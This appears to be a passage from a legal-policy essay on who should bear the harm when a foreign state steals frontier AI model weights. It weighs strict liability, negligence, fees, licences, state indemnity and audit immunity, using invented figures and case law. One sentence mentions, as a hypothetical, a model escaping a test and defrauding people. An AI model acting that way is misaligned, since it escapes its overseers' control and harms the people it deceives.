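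In another variation on the invented example, delay is better for society even though the model has large outside benefits. Suppose that within a year hospitals and banks will have fixed many of the flaws a stolen copy of B could exploit, which cuts the harm from a theft to $60bn. With $5bn of outside benefits, B's net benefit to society is $2.5bn if the developer builds it now and $6.5bn if it waits a year. Under negligence, the developer has no reason to wait. Under strict liability, it would lose $2.5bn by building B now and gain $1.5bn by building it next year, so it would wait.

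Waiting would be a mistake for society if it reduced B's total value of $13bn by more than $4bn. A strictly liable developer would never build B if the delay reduced the model's value to the developer by more than $1.5bn, perhaps because a rival launched first, even if society would still gain from having it. Slower development can also delay the defences that make waiting worthwhile, since hospitals may need models like B to find the flaws in their software.

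The case for slowing down also depends on where rivals get their capabilities. If they mainly copy US models, through theft or distillation, slower US development slows them too and gives everyone more time to prepare. If they can build equally dangerous models independently, a US delay gives the attacker's targets no extra time to prepare. A theft would then add little harm, so charging B's developer the full $100bn would delay a model that society should have had a year earlier.

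## Whether it is fair to charge the victim of the theft

A legislature that made developers strictly liable for stolen weights would have to justify charging a company that had taken due care and was still robbed by a foreign intelligence service. In the invented example, the company would owe $100bn. Most people think a robbery victim deserves sympathy, but so does a patient who dies because someone used the stolen model to attack a hospital. If the thief never pays, the loss has to fall on the company, the patient or the public.

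### The developer's objections

The developer's most natural objection is that the thief committed the wrong. A spy agency chose to break in, and its officers, or whoever they gave the copy to, chose to attack a hospital. People normally blame the person who commits a crime, not the owner of whatever the criminal used. The 2013 North Carolina ruling, about a dangerous object that a third party took, fits that view.

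The thief should pay first, but foreign states rarely pay. The loss then falls on either the developer or the person injured, and the thief's guilt is as good a reason to spare one as the other. Theft is also foreseeable when the danger of a thing depends mainly on who gets hold of it. Governments have already agreed to treaties that make nuclear operators pay for harm done with material stolen from them.

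The developer can also object that it took every reasonable precaution. It kept criminals out, and spending more would have done little to stop a state. To many people, an order to pay damages implies blame, and it seems wrong to blame a company for not taking precautions that would have made little difference.

Another argument against charging the developer is that defence against foreign states is the government's job. A developer pays taxes for an army and intelligence services, can't lawfully hack back, and lacks classified information that might help it stop an attack. This is a good reason for the government to contribute, but a weaker one for leaving the loss with the patient, who also paid taxes for that protection and did much less to attract the attack. Similarly, a company that built an explosives store beside a town could leave enemy bombers to the air force, but it would still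 have chosen to build there.

Finally, the developer's own loss has little bearing on who should pay for the patient's, even if the state passes the weights to a rival company and the developer loses years of advantage. If thieves let a tiger out of a private zoo and it injures a neighbour, the owner's loss of the tiger does not make the neighbour's injury any easier to bear.

### The choice to build

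These objections all start from a point when the model is already on the developer's servers, but the developer could have declined to train it or deleted it later. A hospital can update its software, but its patients had no say in whether the model existed.

How much the choice to build a model counts against its developer depends on the model. If model B in the invented example brings no benefits to outsiders, a developer that knows the figures and builds it anyway gains $7.5bn by exposing strangers to $10bn of expected harm. Building it is close to ordinary carelessness, even if the developer guards the weights well. Someone who thinks that only the blameworthy should pay can therefore accept charging B's developer.

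Model A is a harder case, because society gains $19.5bn from it even after counting the expected harm. Its developer could have chosen not to build it, but nobody could reasonably have asked for that, so a charge on A needs a justification that doesn't depend on blame.

*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) discusses *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1910. A captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm because leaving would have been foolhardy. The storm threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court accepted that the captain had acted reasonably, but it made the shipowner pay because he had knowingly used the dock owner's property to save his own.

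A's developer had more choice than the captain, since it could have trained a safer model, or none, without risking anyone's life. If the shipowner had to pay for a reasonable decision made under that much pressure, it is hard to see why a developer should not have to pay for a reasonable decision to pursue a profit. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the damage to the dock came from a storm rather than a criminal. The captain also used the dock, whereas a developer doesn't use the patients it puts at risk.

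A developer might argue that a rival would have built the same model anyway. If so, declining to build it would have protected nobody, which is a serious objection to strict liability as a deterrent but a weaker objection to its fairness. A company that profits from a risky business can't expect strangers to pay for the damage just because another company would have made those profits instead.

### Who gains and who is exposed

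The simplest argument for charging the developer is that whoever takes the gains should bear the costs. In *Powell v Fall*, sparks from a steam traction engine on a public road set fire to a farmer's haystack, although the driver had taken all reasonable care. The Court of Appeal upheld the judgment against the engine's owner in 1880. "If the use of the machine is profitable, the owner ought to pay compensation," the court reasoned. Model A fits this principle well, because its developer can pay for the expected damage and still make a large profit.

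The principle is also easier to accept because the damages would come out of the shareholders' investment. Shareholders can lose no more than they put in, while their potential gains are unlimited. The people injured may lose their health or their lives, and they had no share in the profits. But the argument assumes that the owner takes all the gains. If many other people also benefit from a model, the same principle suggests they should bear some of the cost.

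Fletcher bases his own argument on risk instead of profit. He argues that people have a right to compensation for harm from a risk greater in degree, and different in kind, from the risks they impose on the person who harmed them. He calls such risks nonreciprocal. A pilot endangers the people living under the flight path, who pose no comparable risk to the pilot, so the pilot should pay for ground damage without proof of fault. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither should pay for a collision unless one was negligent. The victim's right does not depend on how useful the activity is to society.

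Under Fletcher's principle, hospital patients have a strong claim against an AI developer because they pose no risk to it comparable to the risk its weights pose to them. A rival developer that also holds dangerous weights has a much weaker claim. If a thief used a stolen model to sabotage the rival, the two companies would resemble the two pilots, and the rival would have to prove negligence.

Fletcher asks separately whether the defendant has an excuse, such as having had no way to know of the risk. Developers cannot claim that excuse after years of public warnings. Being unable to stop the attacker does not excuse them either, because Fletcher's test is whether people ought to be able to avoid a risk, and the developer could have avoided this one by not creating the weights. His argument is weakest on whether the developer has imposed the risk or only made it possible for a thief to impose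 it. His standard examples of strict liability involve aircraft, reservoirs and wild animals, which can do damage without anyone intending it, whereas weights on a server harm nobody until a person decides to use them.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care about nonreciprocity for its own sake. He argues that it is overridden by how far each side could have avoided the risk and how the benefits of the risky activity are distributed. When weights are stolen, both considerations usually favour the injured too, since the developer could have declined to build the model and takes a large part of the gains. But they would reduce the developer's liability in some cases where nonreciprocity alone would not. For example, a bank that ignored a known software flaw for years could have avoided much of its loss, and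 a hospital that used the same model to treat its patients shared in the benefits.

### The risks typical of a business

Some courts and scholars support enterprise liability, the idea that a business should pay for the accidents that typically go with its work, whether or not it was careless. *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (Keating 1997) takes its guiding idea from Judge Henry Friendly, who wrote in 1968 that a business can't justly disclaim responsibility for accidents "characteristic of its activities". Friendly was writing about employers' liability for wrongs their employees commit at work, so the idea already covers some deliberate acts by other people. But a developer doesn't choose or supervise a foreign spy, as an employer does its staff.

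Theft by a state is a characteristic risk of holding frontier weights, unlike other thefts from the same company. If a thief stole one of the developer's vans and ran someone over, the accident would have nothing to do with AI, because almost any company could lose a van. Very few companies own something that a foreign government would spend years trying to copy, and the leading AI developers publicly plan for such attempts.

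Keating thinks enterprise liability is fairer than negligence, provided the business can spread the cost of accidents across the people who benefit from the risk. A manufacturer does this by adding a little to the price of each product. A developer would find it much harder, since liability for theft gives it little reason to raise its price and insurers sell far too little cover. Enterprise liability is attractive because many people each pay a little, but a single theft might bankrupt one company.

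Keating cites a study by James Henderson of American products liability decisions, which found that judges appealed to fairness more than to efficiency. Those who relied on fairness also seemed to have more trouble explaining why it supported their decision. A court that felt sure a developer should be liable for a stolen model might have the same trouble, especially if the developer had been careful.

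### Liability without fault

Many philosophers of tort law think its purpose is corrective justice, or restoring the balance between two people after one has wrongfully harmed the other. Liability without fault is hard for them to justify because the defendant has done nothing wrong. According to Keating, Ernest Weinrib objects that spreading losses and deterring accidents do not belong among the aims of private law, since neither arises from the relationship between the person who did the harm and the person who suffered it. Fletcher makes a similar objection to loss spreading, which he considers a matter of how society should distribute wealth.

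Keating replies that his principle does depend on what a business has done. It makes a company pay because the company chose to carry on an activity that exposes others to a particular danger, not because it is rich. For stolen weights, the strength of this reply depends on how closely building a model is linked to the harm a thief does. Someone who follows Weinrib could say that the thief did the harm, so the balance needs restoring only between the thief and the patient.

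Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, describes how scholars who see tort law as a matter of justice have struggled to justify strict liability. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, who see tort law as a way for victims of wrongs to seek redress, admitted in 2010 that strict liability "does not fit" their theory. By 2016 they were defending it for people who unilaterally impose well-known, well-defined and substantial risks on others, even if they do so carefully. The risk from stolen weights is well known, and it is substantial if the developer's own warnings are right. But it is poorly defined, because experts disagree widely about the chance of theft and the harm depends on what the thief wants.

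Tilley also describes John Gardner's defence, that strict liability is fair when people have fair warning that it applies to what they are about to do. This supports passing a statute before training starts, because a developer can then decide whether the model is worth the risk, and it counts against a judge announcing the rule after a theft. A new statute might fairly cover models already on the developer's servers if it left enough time to delete them, though the developer would still lose what it spent on training.

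Tilley objects that these defences do not settle which activities deserve strict liability. Her own answer is that people wrong others when they hand a machine the attention they owe them personally. She would therefore apply strict liability to driverless cars but negligence to cars that merely assist a driver. Her theory gives people injured by a stolen model little help against the developer, because the thief, not the developer, put the model in charge of dealing with them.

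Ramakrishnan thinks that justice between the two parties is central to tort law, but he finds both the law and ordinary moral thinking deeply divided about when it favours strict liability. He also argues that, for risks as large as a biological catastrophe, preventing harm and preserving benefits may matter much more. He points out that a liability rule can also treat third parties unjustly. If the charge stops a developer from building a model that would have helped hospitals find flaws in their software, patients lose protection so that justice can be done between two other parties.

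### What liability adds to self-interest

A developer already has a reason to guard its weights, because a theft could cost it sales. Suppose, as a variation on the invented example, that any theft would cost the developer $10bn in lost sales. Spending $0.5bn a year to remove the criminals' 20% chance of success would save it $2bn a year on average, so it would buy that security even if it never had to pay damages. It would do so as long as a theft cost it more than $2.5bn.

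The developer already bears its own losses from a theft, so liability adds only the harm to other people. This doesn't affect the $0.5bn, which the developer spends anyway, but it matters for the complete $7bn programme, which would lower the state's chance of stealing the weights from 10% to 2%. That programme saves the developer only $0.8bn a year in its own expected losses, but $8.8bn a year if it must also compensate the other people harmed. So where a defence against a state exists but is expensive, a developer won't buy it out of self-interest alone.

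Self-interest also gives developers the least reason to guard against some of the most dangerous thieves. A company that steals a model to compete with its developer takes customers, so the developer will want to stop it. But an intelligence service that keeps the copy secret and uses it to break into foreign hospitals may cost the developer almost nothing. If the developer would lose $1bn from such a theft, for instance, the $7bn programme saves it only $0.08bn a year.

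The developer also has a reason to take care because its reputation could suffer if the theft becomes public. But customers may not blame a company for a theft by a foreign state if it had plainly tried to prevent it, and public sympathy would reduce the developer's loss without reducing anyone else's.

### Compensation and deterrence pull apart

In the invented example, strict liability stops B, so B is never stolen and nobody needs compensation for its theft. Strict liability does not change what A's developer does in the first year, but if a state steals A, the people harmed receive $100bn.

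Charging A's developer in that first year would prevent nothing, and Ramakrishnan's point about very large risks gives no reason to charge it either, so the case for doing so rests entirely on fairness. Someone who thinks the law should move losses only to change behaviour would leave the loss with the injured, while someone persuaded by *Vincent* or *Powell v Fall* would make the developer pay, even though paying would not change what it does next time.

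Taxing each dangerous model at $10bn a year would stop B just as effectively, but the injured would receive nothing unless the government chose to spend the money on them. Economists sometimes recommend separating deterrence from compensation in this way. Keating (2001) describes Jennifer Arlen's proposal that, for one class of accidents, courts should use damages only to penalise careless behaviour, while people buy insurance against their own losses.

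Arlen's division of labour works poorly for strangers injured by a stolen model. Those who could buy cover against a state attack would pay premiums against a danger that someone else created for profit. Those who could not would bear the loss, however well the sanction worked.

Fairness also requires that the injured be able to collect what the developer owes them. A developer with $40bn of assets could pay at most two-fifths of the harm in the example. Sharing that money equally may seem fairer than compensating only the victims who claim first, but that is an argument about how to divide the developer's assets and gives no reason to let the developer keep them.

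### Sharing the loss with the state

Most of the arguments for charging the developer also apply, to some degree, to its home government. The government is responsible for defence, and the public enjoys benefits that the developer does not collect. In the United States, the government also uses the models.

If those who benefit should pay, the public's share of the loss should match its share of the benefits. Suppose again that model B is worth $8bn a year to its developer and $5bn to the public. The public then receives about 38% of the benefits.

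| Share of damages the public pays (invented figures) | Developer's expected payment per year | Developer's gain from model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10bn | −$2.5bn |
| 25% | $7.5bn | Nothing |
| 38%, the same as its share of B's benefits | $6.2bn | $1.3bn |
| 50% | $5bn | $2.5bn |

With a 38% public share the developer builds B, which is the right result because society gains $2.5bn from it. Here a fair division also gives the developer roughly the right incentive. If B brings no outside benefits, the same division leaves the developer with the whole bill, so it doesn't build B. But if a government had promised a fixed share above 25% without asking what the public gets, taxpayers would in that case be helping to pay for a model that does more harm than good.

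A public share of liability would also give the government a financial reason to help, though the prospect of an attack on hospitals ought to be reason enough. If classified advice lowered the state attacker's chance of success from 10% to 4%, expected harm would fall by $6bn a year. A government responsible for 38% of the harm would save $2.3bn of that, compared with nothing at present.

The court in *Powell v Fall* rejected sharing of this kind, saying that neither the community nor the injured person should bear the loss. Porcaro similarly says that strict liability would keep AI companies from "socializing their costs". Keating argues in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability* that the cost of an injury should not be spread across unrelated activities. But taxpayers are connected to frontier AI if their government buys and subsidises it, and their own gains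 from it are large.

It is less clear whether public encouragement should increase the government's share. Official approval can protect a company without making the public pay, as happened with the railways. In *Vaughan v The Taff Vale Railway Company*, decided in 1860, sparks from a locomotive burned a wood beside the line. The court held that a railway company with Parliament's authority to run locomotives was not liable if it had taken every possible precaution, so the owner of the wood bore the loss. Twenty years later, in *Powell v Fall*, the owner of a traction engine had no such statutory protection and had to pay for a haystack the engine had set on fire.

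Public encouragement of AI could work in the same way if a court excused the developer because of it and nobody compensated the injured. The developer's claim that it was serving a national purpose is an argument for the nation to compensate them. Congress accepted a similar argument after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it limited the airlines' liability and set up a public fund for the victims.

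How strong the case is for the public sharing the loss depends on what the government did. Allowing companies to train dangerous models is a weak reason, since by that reasoning the government would owe part of the damage from every legal activity. Paying for a model or asking a company to build one is a much stronger reason, because the government then resembles a customer who ordered the work. Subsidies fall somewhere in between, depending partly on how the industry obtained them. Wilde's *Railway Sparks* describes how railway interests in Parliament defeated attempts to replace the common law with much stricter legislation. If AI companies won public support mainly by lobbying, it would be odd to treat that support as the public's own decision to accept the risk.

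If the public shares the loss, someone must decide which country's taxpayers should pay. A foreign state may use a stolen American model to attack a hospital in Poland or Kenya, whose patients did not vote for the American government's AI policy and may have gained little from the model. They have a claim on American taxpayers for the same reason they have one on the developer, because both helped create the danger and benefited from it. A fund that compensated only American citizens would leave those patients to sue the developer alone. If the public's share also reduced what the developer owed, they would be worse off than under strict liability without sharing.

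## Taxes, licences and state indemnity compared with liability

A government that paid part of the loss from a stolen model would also have good reason to act before the theft. It could charge developers a yearly fee for keeping dangerous models, or forbid them to keep such models without strong security. It could take over both the liability and the protection of the weights, or exempt developers who pass an audit from liability. When strict liability works mainly as a tax, lawsuits are a slow and uncertain way to collect it, and one of these tools might work better.

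### Four differences between lawsuits and rules

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide whether society should control a risk through lawsuits after an accident or through safety rules beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who create it can pay for the harm, whether they may escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

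A developer knows what its models can do, what they earn and how much research it would lose by isolating them. Intelligence agencies know more about which states want the weights and how those states break in. Officials who set a fee or a security standard could ask the agencies for that information, but a developer estimating its own liability usually can't. Officials would still have to rely on the developer to estimate the lost research, and the developer has reason to exaggerate it.

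The next two factors count against liability. In the invented example, a developer with $40bn that expects half of all claims to fail faces a charge of $2bn a year instead of $10bn. Shavell adds that liability makes good use of what victims know, so it works best when they can see how they were harmed. A patient whose hospital loses its computer systems can't tell whether a stolen model was involved, but an intelligence agency might be able to.

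Liability is normally cheaper to run than taxes or licences, because courts and lawyers have nothing to do until someone suffers harm, whereas inspectors and tax collectors work every year. This saving is small for frontier AI, which has only a few developers to inspect. Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and related costs amount to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reports that victims get about half of the money awarded, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme. These figures come from ordinary cases, and one mass claim against a single company might cost proportionally less.

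In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators know too little about the risk and injurers may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better. For weight theft, the useful question is therefore what to combine with liability.

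### A yearly fee

The most direct substitute for liability is a yearly fee on every model above a set level of danger. A developer with $40bn could not pay $100bn after a theft, but it could pay $10bn a year from what model A earns. The developer owes the fee whether or not anyone steals the weights, so it can't save money by hiding a theft. It also can't count on Congress to rescue it after an attack, although it can lobby for a lower rate. The fee would give the developer a new reason to hide models, including exploratory versions it never plans to sell, so inspectors would have to look for them.

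The main difficulty with a tax is setting the rate. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) examines a tax that depends only on how much of an activity people do, when some of them are more dangerous than others. The best such tax equals the average expected harm, so it is too high for the safer injurers and too low for the dangerous ones. Liability adjusts to each injurer automatically, but all of them pay too little if some victims never sue.

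A variation on the invented example shows both errors. Suppose the expected harm from state theft is $4bn a year for each of half the dangerous models and $16bn for each of the rest, an average of $10bn. Every developer spends $0.5bn on security and can pay any damages, but only half of all claims succeed.

| Yearly gain (invented figures) | Safer model, worth $8bn | More dangerous model, worth $13bn |
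|---|---|---|
| To society | $3.5bn | −$3.5bn |
| To the developer, with a $10bn fee | −$2.5bn | $2.5bn |
| To the developer, under strict liability | $5.5bn | $4.5bn |
| To the developer, under strict liability with a $5bn fee | $0.5bn | −$0.5bn |

The $10bn fee stops the safer model but allows the dangerous one, while strict liability allows both. Combining strict liability with a $5bn fee, the average harm not recovered through lawsuits, allows the safer model and stops the dangerous one. This follows Shavell's general result that injurers should pay for the full harm whenever they lose a lawsuit, and a tax should cover only the harm that never leads to one. He left out injurers who can't pay, and including them would justify a higher fee.

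He also found that a tax on activity alone gives nobody a reason to take precautions. In the original example, unprotected weights cause an expected $30bn of harm a year, so the fee would have to be $30bn. Model A would then only break even, although society would be $19.5bn better off with the model if it had $0.5bn of security. Keeping negligence law alongside the fee would solve most of this problem, because courts would still require that security. The government could also charge less for an isolated model. If isolation lowered the yearly chance of theft by the state from 10% to 2%, the fee could fall from $10bn to $2bn.

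Officials must also decide what to charge for. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, according to *Catastrophic Liability*. Dean Ball, who wrote the private governance paper, argues that such thresholds become outdated quickly. Some did not cover the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training, and companies now update their weights almost weekly. Ball would regulate the company instead, including the models it uses only internally. This approach suits a fee on stored weights, because the company could be charged only for the most dangerous weights it holds, which would avoid counting the same harm several times.

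Weil prefers liability to a tax because a tax requires officials to estimate the risk before any harm has happened. Liability lets the developer make that estimate, and a court measures the harm afterwards. This argument is strong for most accidents but weaker for stolen weights, because the developer gains by believing a low estimate and may never have to pay for the full harm. Still, an official's mistake affects every developer at once. If the government set the fee at $2bn when the expected harm was $10bn, developers would build every model worth more than $2.5bn a year.

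If the legislature set the fee aside for the injured, as Congress did with the tax on vaccines, a fund that received $10bn a year from model A would hold $30bn after three years, and taxpayers would cover most of a $100bn theft. The fund would still spare the injured a lawsuit against the developer. Shavell notes that when care has no effect on the chance of an accident, lawsuits are a waste for society, but victims bring them anyway. In model A's first year, care has almost no effect on the chance of theft.

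### A licence tied to a security level

Under a licensing system, a company could hold models above the danger threshold only if inspectors confirmed that its security met a level set by the regulator, such as SL3 or SL4. The company would pay whatever it cost to reach that level.

A licence works best when an effective defence exists but the developer won't buy it. Under strict liability, a developer with only $40bn wouldn't buy the $7bn programme that lowers the chance that the state steals the weights to 2%, even for model A. A licence would require the developer to buy it, and society would gain $1bn a year.

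A licence is much less useful for controlling the risk that remains. Model B's developer could meet the same standard, build the model and gain $0.5bn a year, although society would lose $1.5bn after counting the remaining expected harm. If no defence does much against a top-tier state, a licence with an achievable standard lets developers pay for almost none of that risk. An unachievable standard is a ban, which would stop model A as well as B.

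Smaller errors also matter. If isolation costs 40% of a model's value, a licence that required it for model A would make society $4bn a year worse off, whereas strict liability would let the developer choose. A regulator could grant exceptions, but every developer would then claim that isolation would cripple its work.

A regulator can raise the security standard in a licence as defences improve. But a company that proves a stronger defence is practical may have to pay for it the following year, so licensing, like negligence liability, gives companies a reason not to look for stronger defences. Public research funding would help more with this than a stricter rule.

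Under a licensing scheme, people harmed by stolen weights also get no compensation unless they can sue. A developer that broke its licence conditions would have a weak defence to a negligence claim, but one that met them would probably owe nothing if a state stole its weights.

### State indemnity in return for control

The government could instead agree to pay everyone injured after a theft by a foreign state, in return for a yearly fee from the developer and the right to run much of its security. It might vet staff, supply classified warnings or house the weights in its own facilities. This would put the cost of a theft on the party that knows most about foreign spies and can usually pay. Price–Anderson is a partial model, since it limits liability in exchange for insurance and federal supervision. *Catastrophic Liability* suggests that a federal body certify AI developers in a similar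 way, with liability capped for those that voluntarily adopt strict safety standards.

The government would set the fee and could afford to lower it if its protection worked. Suppose state-run security costs $3bn a year and cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 4%. The expected payment to the injured falls to $4bn, so a $7bn fee covers both. B's developer still spends $0.5bn on security against criminals, gains $0.5bn a year and builds B. Society gains the same amount, so B is now just worth building, which it wasn't before.

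If the government underestimated the risk, taxpayers would lose money, but the injured would still be compensated. If the true chance of theft without state protection were 20%, a $10bn fee would leave taxpayers to cover another $10bn a year on each model, on average. Developers would have an incentive to encourage an optimistic estimate, and a government that wanted to win an AI race might accept one. An indemnity without a realistic fee would subsidise model B as well as better models.

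A state indemnity would also give the developer less reason to protect the weights. The contract could deal with this by making the developer pay the first part of any loss, or by withdrawing the indemnity if the developer's managers ignored security instructions.

Secrecy is another weakness of state indemnity. An intelligence agency is often the most likely witness to a theft, and its government would owe the damages. If the agency refused to confirm the theft, even for genuine security reasons, the Treasury could avoid paying $100bn. Injured people would need an independent body that could see secret evidence and approve claims without publishing that evidence. The scheme would also have to cover people injured abroad.

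### Immunity for developers that pass an audit

Ball proposes to reward good security and safety with protection from liability. A government commission would license several private bodies, and each developer could choose one to certify it. That body would set technical standards and audit the developer against them once a year. A certified developer would be protected from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

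The private bodies would compete for developers, so they might become lenient to attract them. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that the commission can cancel the licence of a body that ignores violations, and every developer that body certified then loses protection. This penalty is deliberately harsh, so a commission might hesitate to use it when it would suddenly expose the whole industry to lawsuits.

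It isn't clear that the immunity would cover theft. In his outline, Ball refers to misuse "by others", which could include a spy agency, but elsewhere he refers to misuse by users and customers, and a thief is neither. He also accepts that a developer should probably be liable if its own model escaped from a test and defrauded people, or if its badly managed data centre exploded. The theft of weights from a developer's servers is more like those cases than like fraud by a customer.

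If the immunity did cover theft, it would change little for a careful developer that faces only negligence law. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a court would find it careless to keep model B at all. Its expected damages are $1bn a year, so it would spend at most that much on audits and extra security to gain immunity. Under strict liability, immunity would be worth $10bn a year to a developer able to pay in full, so a certifying body could require far more spending on security and audits. Ball wants the immunity partly because he opposes leaving the first standards to judges and juries, but his audits would have more influence if developers without immunity faced strict liability.

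The developer would pay nothing for residual risk under this proposal. If the auditors underestimated the threat, the victims would bear the loss. B's developer would build its model unless the audit cost more than $7.5bn a year.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by an approved private body a defence in lawsuits over injury and property damage. The version signed in September 2026 may differ, so the early text does not settle what protection the act gives a developer whose weights a state steals.

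| Tool | Who sets the price or standard? | What if the risk is higher than expected? | Are the injured paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Developer estimates the risk, court measures the harm | Developer pays more, up to its assets | Yes, if they can prove their claims and the developer can pay |
| Yearly fee | Government | Too many models survive | Only from a fund |
| Licence | Regulator sets a security level | Security is too weak | Only if the developer was careless |
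| State indemnity | Government sets a fee and runs protection | Taxpayers lose money | Yes, if the government admits the theft |
| Immunity after an audit | Private auditors set a standard | The injured lose more | Only after recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |

A fee discourages developers from building weak models even when security can't improve, while a licence is better at making them adopt defences that work. Shavell expected taxes to suit air pollution, because one tonne of a pollutant does much the same harm as another and victims rarely know whom to sue. He expected liability to suit most accidents, in which the danger varies greatly and precautions matter. People harmed through weight theft could rarely sue, as with pollution, but the danger varies greatly between models, as with accidents. That favours a modest fee and a licence alongside liability, with a public fund for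 the injured.

### The laws of 2025 and 2026

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that address how frontier developers protect their weights. These laws mainly require developers to have security and to tell officials about it, and none makes a careful developer pay for a theft.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The act sets no minimum security level. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1m per violation. In the invented example, that is a hundred-thousandth of the harm from one theft.

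SB 53 could help the injured more by revealing thefts. Developers must report certain serious incidents to the state, including the theft of weights if it results in death or injury. This requirement does not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, though a warning would be most useful to hospitals and banks at that stage. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so a patient could not use that law to get one.

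New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its penalties reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, but it gives injured people no new right to sue. Both acts may still matter in an ordinary negligence case, where a developer's broken promises count against it.

The EU's AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. A company with $40bn of turnover could owe $1.2bn, enough to influence its budget. But it owes nothing if its protection was adequate, and the fine goes to the public purse, not to those harmed. A court would have to decide whether protection that can't stop a top-tier state counts as adequate, much as courts would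 have had to interpret "appropriate" in SB 1047.

The EU came closer to addressing compensation with its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for injured people to obtain evidence and prove causation. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that the Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025. The directive relied on developers breaching a duty of care, "a required standard of conduct", so it would not have helped people sue a developer that had met that standard.

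Strict liability has appeared in state bills as well as in the Future of Life Institute's model bill. Rhode Island's S 358, introduced in 2025, would have made developers strictly liable to people injured by a model they weren't using. It did not pass that session. The bill covered conduct that would be a wrong if a person had done it, so a court would have had to decide whether that included the actions of a stolen copy following a foreign spy's instructions.
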